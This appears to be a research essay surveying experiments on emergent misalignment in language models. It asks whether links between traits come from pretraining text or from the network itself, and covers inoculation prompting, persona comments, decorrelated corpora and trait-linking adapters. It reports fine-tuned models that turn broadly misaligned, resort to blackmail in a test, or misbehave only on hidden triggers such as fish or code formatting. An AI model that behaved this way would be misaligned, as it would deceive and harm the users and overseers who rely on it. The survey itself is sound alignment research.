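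All four models still became emergently misaligned when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned them on each of three small, narrow datasets of harmful advice, about medicine, finance and extreme sports. The rates of misalignment varied, but no pretraining corpus gave consistently lower ones. After training on risky financial advice, even the model pretrained with added text about well-behaved AIs recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. By contrast, training the four models instead on another 728 million tokens of harmless Python exercises and multiple-choice questions left them at roughly the misalignment rates they had after post-training.

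Data inheritance predicts this result if emergent misalignment draws on human characters in the training data, because the corpora differed in how often AIs behave well but contained much the same swindlers and bullies. The result counts against the narrower idea that stories about evil AI cause the effect, however, because the filter had removed most of those stories.

This result does not count against learner-driven entanglement, which also predicts that all four models would be vulnerable. The study also cannot show whether the corpora changed the strength of particular links between traits, because the researchers trained only one model on each corpus and scored the fine-tuned models' answers for overall alignment, not for separate traits.

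### One persona repeated across the corpus

Minder and colleagues inserted a short first-person comment into each of about 51 million pretraining documents, roughly 10% of the corpus. A language model wrote the comments to fit a constitution, all in the voice of a single persona representing the future assistant. About half of the annotated text was harmful, so the persona often had reason to object.

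This is the opposite of decorrelation. The persona expresses the same set of values wherever it appears, so the model trains on millions of examples in which one speaker holds all of those values, and none in which that speaker holds some and rejects others.

The researchers compared models with 3 billion weights that were trained on the comments throughout pretraining, only near its end, or both. Two other models were trained without the comments, and one of these got no training signal from the harmful documents. The researchers gave all five models moral dilemmas that the comments had not targeted, and ranked 16 values by how the models' choices favoured them. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest for the two models trained on the comments from the start, while the other three models favoured learning and creativity. The model trained on the comments throughout pretraining chose the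 risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the one trained on plain text.

Removing the training signal from harmful documents, which made up 5.5% of the tokens, did not change which values ranked first, but adding comments from a speaker with definite values did. The model that saw these comments only near the end of training kept the ordinary ranking, so timing also mattered.

Tice and colleagues found that timing mattered less. When they added documents about well-behaved AIs only in the last 1% of pretraining, the misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout. The documents resembled the test questions, which may be why adding them late was enough. A model has to learn links between traits from a great many speakers, so it is safer to use a decorrelated corpus throughout pretraining.

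The persona's effect also depended on scale. In models with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, it changed the rate of risky choices by only about 2 points and didn't change the ranking of values. A team that tested decorrelated corpora at that size might find no difference between them and wrongly conclude that the correlations don't matter. At the same size, third-person comments did little to make a model follow the constitution, so speakers in a decorrelated corpus should probably speak in the first person.

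One experiment comes close to a test of data inheritance. The persona's comments and the answers in the post-training data both cite numbered articles of the constitution. Minder and colleagues deleted every post-training answer that cited a particular article, trained on the rest, and counted how often the finished assistant still cited that article. Averaged over five articles, the assistant cited the article 21% as often as it did after training on the full data, while the model without the comments never cited it.

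Training the model on some of the persona's habits therefore brought out another habit that the persona had shown in the pretraining data. But the comparison is uneven, because the model pretrained without the comments had no exposure to the articles and could hardly have cited them. A better control would be pretrained on just as many mentions of each article, but from different speakers, much like the independent arm of the decorrelated design.

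Habits that always occur together in a persona can still be separated by changing the network's internals. When the researchers removed the direction that controls refusals, all the models became vulnerable to harmful requests. Their scores on the constitution and the dilemmas also fell, but the two models that had seen the comments from the start kept their lead on both.

Minder and colleagues trained the models further on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching. This weakened every model's values, though the same two models again stayed ahead of the others. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples restored most of what was lost. Chemistry lessons contain little evidence about anyone's character, so this was not a test of emergent misalignment.

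Data inheritance gives little reason to expect that the persona would protect a model from harmful fine-tuning. If the persona never endorses a lie in 51 million appearances, endorsing one is strong evidence that the speaker is someone else. The rest of the corpus then determines what that other speaker is probably like.

### More toxic text and a clearer concept of toxicity

Filtering could even make a trait harder to change without changing others. In the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues studied, making one feature more common pushed the other features' directions away from it. A trait made rare by filtering might therefore overlap more with others. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this idea in a toy network and in small language models in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025).

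They measured how closely the direction of each feature i lines up with any other:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other feature j

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1. A value of 0 means the feature is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means it lies along the same line as one of them. Li and colleagues call this value "entanglement", but it describes directions inside a network, and they did not test for spillover between traits.

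The toy network had to represent 12 features, which were short sequences from three simple generators, in only four dimensions. Even the most even arrangement of 12 directions in four dimensions has an overlap of at least

√((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)) = 0.43

In practice, the overlap was about 0.8. The researchers then made one generator rarer than the other two and trained ten networks on each mixture. Features from the rare generator overlapped more than the rest, and the difference shrank as that generator became more common.

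For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open language model, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus posts from the online forum 4chan, which made up 0% to 25% of the data. They then trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic statements from the activity of single attention heads, which are small parts of each layer. On average, the classifiers were about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate for the model with 25% 4chan text than for the model with none, and more of the heads yielded highly accurate classifiers.

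The models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan posts in their training data grew, but they were also easier to correct. The researchers steered each model away from toxicity by shifting the activity of 30 attention heads. After steering, the models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than the model trained only on clean text. They also kept more of their general ability for a given reduction in toxicity. The benefit began to shrink beyond a certain share of 4chan text.

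The evidence from OLMo-1B is less direct than the evidence from the toy network. A more accurate classifier shows that toxicity is easier to detect in OLMo-1B, but not that the direction for toxicity has moved away from those of other concepts. Nearly all the added toxic text came from one anonymous forum, so adding it made toxicity more frequent but also more closely correlated with that forum's slang, jokes and politics. A better test would use toxic text from many kinds of writers.

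Tice and colleagues may have seen the same effect. Their model trained on text about misbehaving AIs started out worse than the model trained on ordinary text, but after post-training it chose bad actions less often. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. However, some of their models that saw such text only late in training remained more misaligned.

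Minder and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that a clearer representation of harmful behaviour may also be easier for an attacker to exploit.

If rare traits overlap more with other traits, filtering could increase the spillover that remains. In the artificial-world sweep, however, one behaviour appeared to spread further when it was more common in pretraining, which suggests the opposite. Neither result is strong enough to establish whether making a trait rarer increases or reduces spillover.

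### Text from before 1931

Training a model only on old text excludes modern writing about AI without a list of forbidden words. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law.

In October 2026, Levine and David Africa reported reproducing emergent misalignment in talkie. A search in December 2026 found only a summary of this result, without misalignment rates, so it is hard to judge how strong the effect was.

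This corpus should contain little for an AI assistant to imitate, apart from a few stories about artificial beings, such as *Frankenstein*. If the result holds up, emergent misalignment does not require modern writing about AI. Results from Tice and colleagues' filtered model also support this conclusion.

But old text still contains correlations between human traits. Novels and trial reports from before 1931 describe many people who are both cruel and dishonest, so data inheritance predicts that talkie would learn to connect the two traits. Learner-driven entanglement also predicts emergent misalignment in talkie, because a network that links traits by itself would do so with text from any period.

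Some traits may correlate differently in older text than in modern text. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* compares using the model to talking with an educated gentleman of the high imperial era, well read but full of bad ideas. Polite writers in such a corpus may express contempt for other peoples more often than polite writers on the modern web.

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on recent web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. A team could measure how politeness correlates with contempt in each corpus, then fine-tune both models on the same polite answers. If data inheritance is correct, contempt should rise more, or fall less, in the model whose corpus links it more closely to politeness. The corpora differ in many other ways, including errors from scanning old pages, so this would be weaker evidence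 than a decorrelated corpus could provide, but the team could still predict the direction of the difference in advance.

Some later documents must have got through talkie's date filter, because the model can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. But the developers avoided modern chat transcripts when they trained the conversational version, since these would have shown it how a modern assistant behaves.

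### Tracing misaligned features to documents

If pretraining text links bad traits together, researchers might be able to find the documents responsible. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched for such documents using four open models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security, and another on good answers about the same subject. The copies trained on harmful answers gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of general questions, while those trained on good answers almost never did.

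Vetter and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, as Wang and colleagues had done with GPT-4o, to find the internal features that differed most between the two copies. Most of these features had no obvious connection with misbehaviour. The researchers used the features' descriptions to choose about 30 per model that seemed relevant, such as those for deception, sarcasm or requests to ignore safety rules.

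About a fifth of the chosen features produced misaligned answers when strengthened in the well-behaved copies. The largest effect came from a feature in Gemma 3 27B that responds to attempts to turn an assistant "evil". Strengthening it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, more than any of the harmful fine-tuning had. In the other three models, features picked at random from those that had changed most almost never produced misaligned answers.

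In Gemma 2 9B, three features each raised the misalignment rate above 30%. One made the model demand that the whole world worship it, another made it lay down moral rules about gender, and the third made it call for mass mobilisation. This variety is hard to explain with a single feature for general badness. Pretraining text that contained several kinds of bad character, each with its own combination of traits, could explain it, though the network could also have formed the combinations itself.

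Vetter and colleagues next ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the features that caused misalignment. The highest-ranked documents often contained stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. The models' pretraining data are not public, so the researchers used an open corpus instead.

As with the villain feature in GPT-4o, a document can activate a feature without having helped create it. Only pretraining again without these documents would show whether they created the link.

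The team tested whether fine-tuning on the documents could cause emergent misalignment. The original human-written text did not reliably cause it, but requests and replies that a language model had written from the same content did, across different models. Before this study, every dataset known to cause emergent misalignment had also come from a language model.

Human writing may still play a part in the effect. Pretraining on human text could create the links between traits, and later training on an assistant's replies could bring them out. Under the persona selection model, a harmful reply from the Assistant, unlike a story about a villain, is evidence about the Assistant's character.

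Text from language models may also contain patterns that human writing lacks. Models can pick up traits from such patterns through subliminal learning, but this rarely happens between models with different starting weights, so it is unlikely to explain an effect that appears across different models. More ordinary features of model-written prose could still contribute.

The original documents and the synthetic data differed in both format and authorship, so the experiment can't show which difference explains the result. Training on harmful replies written by people, in the same request-and-answer format as the synthetic data, would separate the two. If these replies caused emergent misalignment as readily as the synthetic ones, format would be the likely reason that the original documents did not.

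## Creating and removing links between traits by fine-tuning

Researchers can also fine-tune a trained model to try to link two of its traits, or to separate two that already go together. If either works, the architecture cannot have permanently fixed whether those traits go together.

### A love of owls tied to bad financial advice

In 2026 an independent researcher published a proof of concept that tied an arbitrary trait to emergent misalignment. The researcher froze a finished adapter and trained the model's own weights with the adapter attached, the reverse of the usual practice.

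The first version linked writing in capitals to a love of owls in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion weights. The researcher converted the model's own answers to neutral prompts into capitals and trained an adapter on them. For about a thousand everyday instructions, the researcher then collected an ordinary answer and one the model wrote after being told it loved owls. Training alternated between batches that taught the model the owl answers with the adapter attached and batches that taught it the ordinary answers with the adapter detached. The model behaved normally once the adapter was removed, but anything that recreated the adapter's effect inside the network should also have made the model express a love of owls.

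The researcher tried five ways of making the model write in capitals and asked for its favourite animal each time. The model often named owls when the capitals came from a newly trained adapter, a steering vector, six examples in the prompt, or a reply already begun in capitals. A system prompt asking for capitals had much less effect. The researcher suspects that a model obeying such a request is still acting as its usual assistant, while the other four methods move it away from that persona.

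The second version replaced capitals with misalignment. The researcher used the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and an adapter trained on risky financial advice. After training a new adapter on the same financial advice, the model named owls 91.7% of the time on average. It named them 64.2% and 74.2% of the time after training on two other datasets that cause emergent misalignment, though these results varied more. The link therefore depended partly on something that the three kinds of harmful training have in common.

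Pretraining text is very unlikely to have connected reckless investment tips with owls, so the later training must have created this link. But no training document showed a speaker who both gave bad advice and loved owls; the bad advice was present only through the adapter's weights. The experiment shows that a network can hold an arbitrary link between traits, but not whether it would learn one from text about people who have both. It also tested only one direction, so making the model love owls might not make it misaligned.

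### Weakening emergent misalignment

The same researcher then tried to weaken a link the model already had. Each round began with a new adapter trained on bad medical advice. The researcher then trained the model's own weights so that, on prompts outside medicine, its predicted probabilities matched the original model's, both with and without the adapter attached. This taught the model to cancel the adapter's effects on other subjects. The table shows how often models gave misaligned answers after harmful fine-tuning, with and without five of these rounds beforehand.

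| Harmful advice | Other subjects, before | Other subjects, after | Same subject, before | Same subject, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 26% | 11% | 56% | 46% |
| Financial | 50.9% | 26% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| Sports | 21.5% | 8.9% | 89.5% | 90.8% |

The financial and sports results are the most informative, because the five rounds had used only medical adapters. The model still learned to give bad advice about money and sport, but the misconduct spread about half as far. The researcher takes this as a sign that the assistant persona had become harder to dislodge.

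The training may instead have made every kind of change spread less. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Inoculation Adapters* that when a study tries to preserve a narrow habit and suppress a broad one, any method that limits generalisation will look good, whether or not it separates the two traits. They therefore used pairs of traits that both spread, such as answering in French and emergent misalignment, and tried to keep only one. Penalising departures from the original model's predictions did worst overall among the methods they compared across nine such set-ups.

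That penalty was applied during the harmful fine-tuning, whereas the owl researcher's training came before it, so the two results are not directly comparable. A simple check would be to fine-tune the treated model to answer questions about money in French. If French also spread to other subjects only half as much as it did before the five rounds, the rounds would have made the model harder to change in general rather than breaking a particular link.

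### Habits learned from characters in stories

*Story Imprinting* created links between traits using text alone, by fine-tuning Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about people helping one another. The helper was kind and polite in half of the stories and dismissive in the other half. When told not to do something, the polite helpers started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. A second dataset swapped the two animals.

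Averaged over both versions, the Assistant picked up the polite helpers' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive helpers' habit in about 10%. If this difference arose only because bees were easier to learn than crows, swapping the habits between the two groups would have cancelled it. The swap is a small version of the reversed arm in the decorrelated design, because both datasets contain the same habits and differ only in which helpers have them.

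The researchers chose nonsensical habits so they could tell where a change came from. If the dismissive characters had told lies, a dismissive model that lied might have learned to lie from the stories, from its pretraining text, or as a side effect of fine-tuning. A model is unlikely to have learned from pretraining that dismissive people change the subject to crows.

The stories linked each habit to a disposition. When a system prompt made the Assistant dismissive, it switched to the dismissive characters' animal. Changing one trait brought out another, and the stories determined which one. Fine-tuning the model on dismissive answers that never mention animals, and then telling it not to do something, would match the spillover experiments more closely.

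Another experiment used an ordinary trait, a liking or dislike for spreadsheets. The researchers wrote stories in which a helper's body language suggested this preference, though the helper never mentioned it and always gave good advice. A model trained on neutral stories chose spreadsheet work over emotional support 43% of the time. This rose to 66% after training on stories about helpers who liked spreadsheets and fell to 16% after stories about helpers who disliked them. The stories about liking spreadsheets also led the model to choose logic puzzles over comforting films and books 61% of the time, compared with 36%. None of the stories featured logic puzzles, so fine-tuning must have drawn on a connection that the model already had.

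The researchers found a less obvious connection, between the Assistant and elite universities. They wrote stories with the name of the helper's university left blank and filled it in last, so the stories differed only in that name. The Assistant adopted the habits of helpers from elite universities 49.6% of the time and those of helpers from other universities 21.7% of the time, although nobody had trained it to identify with Yale or Cambridge. The researchers suggest that it may merely resemble people from elite universities, for instance in its technical knowledge, or that post-training may have favoured such a character because it performed better.

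These effects may be weaker in real pretraining. The bees-and-crows result largely held in a base model, but mixing the stories with text resembling pretraining data made the habits transfer much less. The characters may also have differed in unplanned ways, since making a character dismissive takes more than changing a single word.

### When two traits always appear together

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) studied data in which two traits appear in every example. They rewrote the answers to short mathematics questions in Spanish and entirely in capitals, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. The model learned both traits and also showed them in ordinary conversation.

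Adding one sentence to the training prompts could prevent the model from learning one of the habits. In one case, the system prompt during training was "You always speak in Spanish". When it was removed after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the added sentence was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals. The training answers were identical in both cases.

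Tan and colleagues favour the explanation that the prompt makes one trait unsurprising. A model told to speak Spanish already gives Spanish words a high probability, so training does little to make it speak Spanish in general. It still gives capital letters a low probability, so it has to change to predict them.

They tested this by creating a new association. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that Alice writes in capitals and Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. In this second round of training, the prompt "You are Bob" limited the learning of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did, so the association learned from the first dataset changed which trait the model learned from the second. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, and it is unclear why.

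The method also works on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts sharply reduced broad misalignment after training on insecure code or on cheating at tasks, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Training on odd but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, had also caused some misalignment, and the prompt reduced that too. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model treats these answers as signs of ill intent and that the prompt explains that intent.

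The traits separate less completely than the first results suggest. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, repeated the experiment with Spanish and capitals and found that a fixed training prompt suppressed both habits. In some of their other experiments, irrelevant prompts also suppressed traits. A model can learn to show its trained traits only when it sees the training prompt, so removing the prompt hides both the wanted and the unwanted ones. When the researchers varied the prompt's wording during training, the wanted trait usually returned, but the unwanted one also partly returned.

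### How the rest of the data decides which feature gets the credit

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, propose a regression model of how a network might divide the credit when two features always occur together. Suppose that nₚ training examples carry a trait, and that each contains both a task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the name Michael. Another n꜀ examples contain a similar task but neither the name nor the trait. Let x be the share of the trait credited to the task and y the share credited to the name. Leaving out random noise, the network chooses the values that minimise

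nₚ(1 − x − y)² + q·n꜀·x² + a·x² + c·y²

The first term is the error on examples with the trait, and the second is the error on those without it. The number q runs from 0, when the tasks in the two groups are unrelated, to 1, when they match. The last two terms are a penalty for moving away from the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because a name is a small part of a prompt and the weights would have to change more to make it matter. The solution for y is

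y = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 examples of the trait alone, the name gets only 3% of the credit. The task gets most of it because the task is easier to credit. Adding 5,000 matching examples without the trait raises the name's share to 63%, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76%. The examples with the trait have not changed, but the task now often occurs without the trait, so the name predicts the trait better. Unrelated examples (q = 0) leave the name's share at 3%.

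Clarke and colleagues compare this with the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal learning. If a light and a tone always come before food, an animal may associate the food with the light. Showing the light without food weakens that association and lets the association between the tone and food grow stronger.

This account measures a trait relative to what the original model would do, which offers one way to understand inoculation prompts. If the prompt already makes the original model speak Spanish, there is no extra Spanish to explain. The account is less able to explain why capitals then spread to ordinary conversation, because it has no term for a general change of habit. It also leaves out the optimiser and cannot explain why a trait sometimes transfers without contrasting examples, so Clarke and colleagues treat it as a simplified hypothesis.

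The same reasoning suggests how a decorrelated corpus could prevent a link between traits. If liars in the training text are nearly always unkind, the text gives little evidence about whether cruel remarks go with lying or with unkindness. Examples of kind liars and unkind truth-tellers provide that evidence, much as the examples without Michael do.

### Links that remain in familiar contexts

A link between traits can seem to have disappeared when fine-tuning has tied it to a narrow feature of the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers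 were misaligned. The misaligned behavior had become tied to fish, which was the best predictor of poison in the recipes.

The effect was larger with the original insecure code. When GPT-4o was trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations, less than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary prompts were misaligned, compared with 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string. Models trained on up to 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code also passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled code.

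The same researchers qualified the earlier finding that training on insecure code causes little misalignment when the user requests the code for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on those examples still became significantly misaligned when test prompts contained cues from the training prompts, so the stated purpose had limited where the misalignment appeared but had not removed it.

The owl researcher's unlinking result needs the same check, because misalignment on other subjects fell by about half but might return if the questions mentioned money or sport in passing. This risk may depend on the training method. Riché and colleagues found fewer and much weaker accidental triggers when they supplied the unwanted trait during training through a frozen adapter instead of a prompt.

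### Why removing a link does not reveal its origin

These experiments count against the strongest form of learner-driven entanglement, in which the architecture ties particular traits together whatever the network learns. Training linked owls to misalignment, and swapping the habits in the stories changed which owner each habit was linked to. A weaker form may still hold, in which the architecture or the starting weights give a network a default link between honesty and kindness that later training can override.

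Breaking a natural link does not distinguish this weaker form from data inheritance. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a test of three base models with 6.9 billion weights each. Two had received alignment pretraining, the approach of Tice and colleagues, and one had been trained on unfiltered text. After harmful fine-tuning, all three gave misaligned answers 6.6% to 7.3% of the time, and a strong inoculation prompt cut this to between 0.2% and 0.3%. The prompt worked equally well regardless of the pretraining text, so its success does not show which text, if any, had created the link.

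*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that researchers extracted a small set of directions from a chat model before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the untouched model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. The harmful fine-tuning therefore used directions that already existed. But as with the villain feature in GPT-4o, locating the link does not show whether several bad traits are represented together because of the text or because of the learner.

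Some spillover may come from the fine-tuning data itself. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* that the choice of training data can link a task to an incidental trait. They fine-tuned a model on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit, and its answers on unrelated political topics also moved to the right. The Reddit posts already combined investment advice with politics, so the model need not have linked the two in pretraining.

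They apply the same account to insecure code, where every example combines a flawed program with a character who hides the flaw. This explains how malice entered the training data, but not why someone who sabotages code should also praise the Nazis. The model must get that link from pretraining, post-training or the learner.

To remove such links, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tune a model once and find the direction in which each adapted weight matrix changed most, written as uvᵀ, where u and v have length 1. They then start again from the original model and remove that direction from every update g:

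g′ = g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

The term in angle brackets is how much of the update lies along that direction. The model keeps its existing component along that direction, but training cannot add to it. In a model with 32 billion weights, this eliminated misalignment from training on insecure code, and the model kept 98% of its performance on the task. In a smaller model, it cut misalignment from bad medical advice to about a fifth and more than halved the political drift.

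In the study of the persona subspace, by contrast, removing the directions from the weight updates hardly changed misalignment, although removing the same directions from the activations had prevented it. The two teams found their directions in different ways, so their results do not contradict each other. But they show that one method can fail to break a link that another breaks easily, so a failed attempt is weak evidence that the architecture makes the link permanent.

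Researchers might learn more from trying to remove links if they first tried it on links of known origin. They could create one link with stories and find another that differs between pretraining seeds, like those that Long and Paulo found between numbers and animals, then measure how much training it takes to break each. If links made by text consistently took more or less training to break than links made by chance, the amount needed to separate honesty from kindness would be a clue to where that link came from. The links compared would have to be equally strong, because a weak link of either kind would probably be easier to break.

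## Obstacles to building a corpus with independent traits

Giving each of the eight profiles 12.5% of the speakers makes honesty, kindness and obedience independent in the assigned profiles. The traits may still be correlated in the text, for instance if the liars always sound cold. If that happened in every arm, it would raise unkindness even in the independent arm, and the team would mistake the increase for residual spillover.

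### When one act shows two traits

Traits can't vary independently in scenes where one action determines several of them. A white lie is both dishonest and kind, and carrying out a cruel order is both obedient and unkind. Suppose the head of a music school orders a teacher to tell a nervous pupil that her poor recital was excellent, and the pupil then asks the teacher how she played. If the teacher follows the order, the answer is obedient and kind but dishonest.

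| Profile | What the teacher does | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, kind, obedient | Nothing fits | Impossible, because the order is to lie |
| Honest, kind, disobedient | Gently admits that it went badly | Easy |
| Honest, unkind, obedient | Nothing fits | Impossible, because the order is to lie |
| Honest, unkind, disobedient | Bluntly says it was bad | Easy |
| Dishonest, kind, obedient | Praises it warmly | Easy |
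| Dishonest, unkind, obedient | Praises it, then mocks her clothes | Needs an unrelated insult |
| Dishonest, kind, disobedient | Pretends not to have heard it | Needs a different lie |
| Dishonest, unkind, disobedient | Says it was even worse than it was | Needs a lie that hurts |

If a team used the six possible profiles equally often, honesty and obedience would have a correlation of −0.5 in this scene. But writers would probably also avoid the three awkward profiles, leaving only kind, obedient liars and disobedient truth-tellers.

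All eight combinations of honesty, kindness and obedience, with each trait present or absent, are believable in a person. A strict official can be honest, unkind and obedient, and a charming thief can be dishonest, kind and disobedient. The difficulty is showing all three traits in one scene, so each trait needs a scene in which the other two are not at stake. To show honesty or dishonesty, a speaker who hasn't read a dull report could admit it or claim to have read it, when nobody's feelings depend on the answer. For kindness, the speaker could help a stranger pick up dropped shopping or walk past. An action works better here than comforting words, which may be untrue. For obedience, the speaker could follow or ignore an instruction to file papers by date. Two versions of each scene give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, all equally easy to write.

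The test prompts also need to keep the traits separate, so the results would apply to honesty about dull reports but might not hold for honesty that hurts somebody.

The text also has to show what the speaker believes, or lies will be indistinguishable from sincere statements. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) describes a language model that labelled the politeness of 135 pieces of feedback on performances such as recitals. It recognised all 31 blunt criticisms but only one of 14 indirect ones. The human labellers knew the speaker's private rating, so they could tell that "It was interesting" was a criticism when the rating was 0 out of 3. A model trained on such remarks without the ratings would learn only that the speaker was polite.

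### Links added by the model that writes the corpus

A corpus this large has to be written mostly by a language model, which was itself trained on ordinary text. When asked for a kind liar, the model may make the liar a little colder than an honest character. A Google DeepMind experiment suggests that deleting the scenes where this happens may not be enough.

In June 2026, Engels and Nanda reported fine-tuning the base version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an open model. Every run used the same prompts, but the answers came from different models. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, the fine-tuned model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it used blackmail in a contrived test. Neither trait persisted when the answers came from Olmo's original data or from two other companies' models.

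To find the examples responsible, the team then picked out the 734 prompts where Gemini or Olmo had mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the date confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The team got a similar result for blackmail with 540 prompts that had led to role play. The researchers suggest that when examples of a behaviour are missing, the student learns it from related behaviour in the remaining answers. They don't know whether the student infers a character from those answers or generalises from milder examples.

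The student's expressions of distress when repeatedly told it was wrong depended on the choice of prompts and hardly at all on which teacher answered them. Plain subliminal learning is also an unlikely explanation for the other two traits, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash do not share starting weights.

This result came from fine-tuning, and pretraining on a corpus from one writer might work differently. It is still a good reason to replace suspect scenes with another writer's instead of deleting them. A team could also build the independent corpus twice, with different writing models, and see whether the residual changes. If it does, at least part of the residual comes from the writer. If it doesn't, both writers might have learned the same link from human text, so the team would need a further check.

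A safer method is to have the model write each scene once without the decisive sentence, then have a program insert either a true statement or a false one. The liar's scene and the truth-teller's scene would then differ only in that sentence. The story experiments varied university names in much the same way.

The team should also train only on the writer's words, not on the probabilities the writer assigned to other words. Askin and colleagues trained a Llama model to imitate the probabilities that a misaligned teacher assigned to reference solutions of mathematics problems. The teacher had written none of the solutions, but the student's misalignment rate reached 21.8%, compared with 6.7% for the original model. The teacher and student started from the same weights, so the danger may be smaller for a new model, but it is easy to avoid.

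### Cues that balanced labels miss

Balancing the labels on a set of photographs did little to remove the link between activity and gender. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained one model to name the activity in a photograph, such as cooking, and a second to guess the person's gender from the first model's scores for each activity. On the original data, the second model guessed correctly 76.9% of the time.

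The researchers next balanced the pictures so that every activity had as many men as women. A model that saw only the correct labels then guessed the gender correctly 54.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. But guesses based on the first model's scores were still right 74.8% of the time.

"Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough" attributes the gender bias that remains in models trained on balanced data to unlabelled features. For example, if children often appear in pictures of cooking, the model may use a child as a sign of cooking. Children appear more often with women, so the model will then predict cooking in more pictures of women, even though the dataset shows equal numbers of men and women cooking.

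Two details make the size of this effect uncertain. The second model received detailed scores in one case and yes-or-no labels in the other, and scores can carry more information. The image model had also already been trained on another collection of photographs that the researchers had not balanced. Training it from scratch would remove this second source of uncertainty.

A mechanical rule for assigning scenes can also create a hidden cue. *JudgeSense* (2026) describes a test set whose question templates rotated in a fixed order while correct and incorrect answers alternated. The two patterns lined up, so the pair of templates always revealed the right answer. The data had passed every check in place at the time. Random assignment would have prevented this, and a decorrelated corpus should also use it to choose which finished scenes go to the same speaker. Later editing could undo the randomization,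 for example if a model smooths a speaker's three scenes into one voice and makes liars sound harsher.

The builders can search for such cues with a version of the gender test. They would train a classifier to guess from the kindness scene alone whether a speaker is honest, then test it on new speakers. In the independent arm, it should be right half the time. If it were right 56% of the time, and equally often for honest and dishonest speakers, its guesses would have a correlation of 0.12 with honesty. By the formula from the worked example, a cue that strong could raise unkindness by 6 points, half of the 12-point residual, if the kindness measure responded to it. The builders would notice accuracy of 56% in a test on 10,000 new speakers, because chance would move the result by only about half a point.

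The team should also test whether a second classifier can tell lies from truths when the decisive sentence is hidden. This would catch other cues in the honesty scene, such as a liar's colder tone. If the corpus passes either test, that shows only that the classifier found no cue, so each classifier should be at least as capable as the model the team plans to train.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues instead trained the image model to make gender hard to recover from its internal activity, which reduced the extra leakage by 53% to 67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points. This method would be a poor choice here because it changes how the network learns, and the experiment is supposed to measure the learner's contribution.

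### Halo effects in the scores

Even a perfect corpus could produce false spillover if the judge model rates lies as unkind because they are lies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it marks one in five kind lies as unkind. In the independent arm of the worked example, fine-tuning raises the share of answers that are lies from 50% to 100%. Kind lies therefore grow from 25% to 50% of answers, and measured unkindness rises from 55% to 60%, although real unkindness stays at 50%.

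A rater's general impression of someone can affect their ratings of separate qualities, which psychologists call a halo effect. The closest evidence for language models comes from essay marking. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 2,377 student essays. When a model gave all its sub-scores for an essay in one reply, a general impression of the essay influenced them. Asking for each sub-score in a separate request halved the effect. Human raters may be no better, since a comparison using the same scoring scheme found no credible sign that the models had a stronger halo effect than trained people.

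Judges of chatbot answers mix their criteria. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reports that judges given five criteria, including correctness and safety, favoured completeness and style in their overall verdicts. A single overall score is even less useful for separating traits. In their criticism of the persona account, Li and colleagues asked a judge for one number covering how "harmful, deceptive, evil, or misaligned" each answer was. This suited their question about general misalignment, but it could not show whether deceit had increased without cruelty. The judge's scores correlated at only 0.60 with a person's scores on 200 answers.

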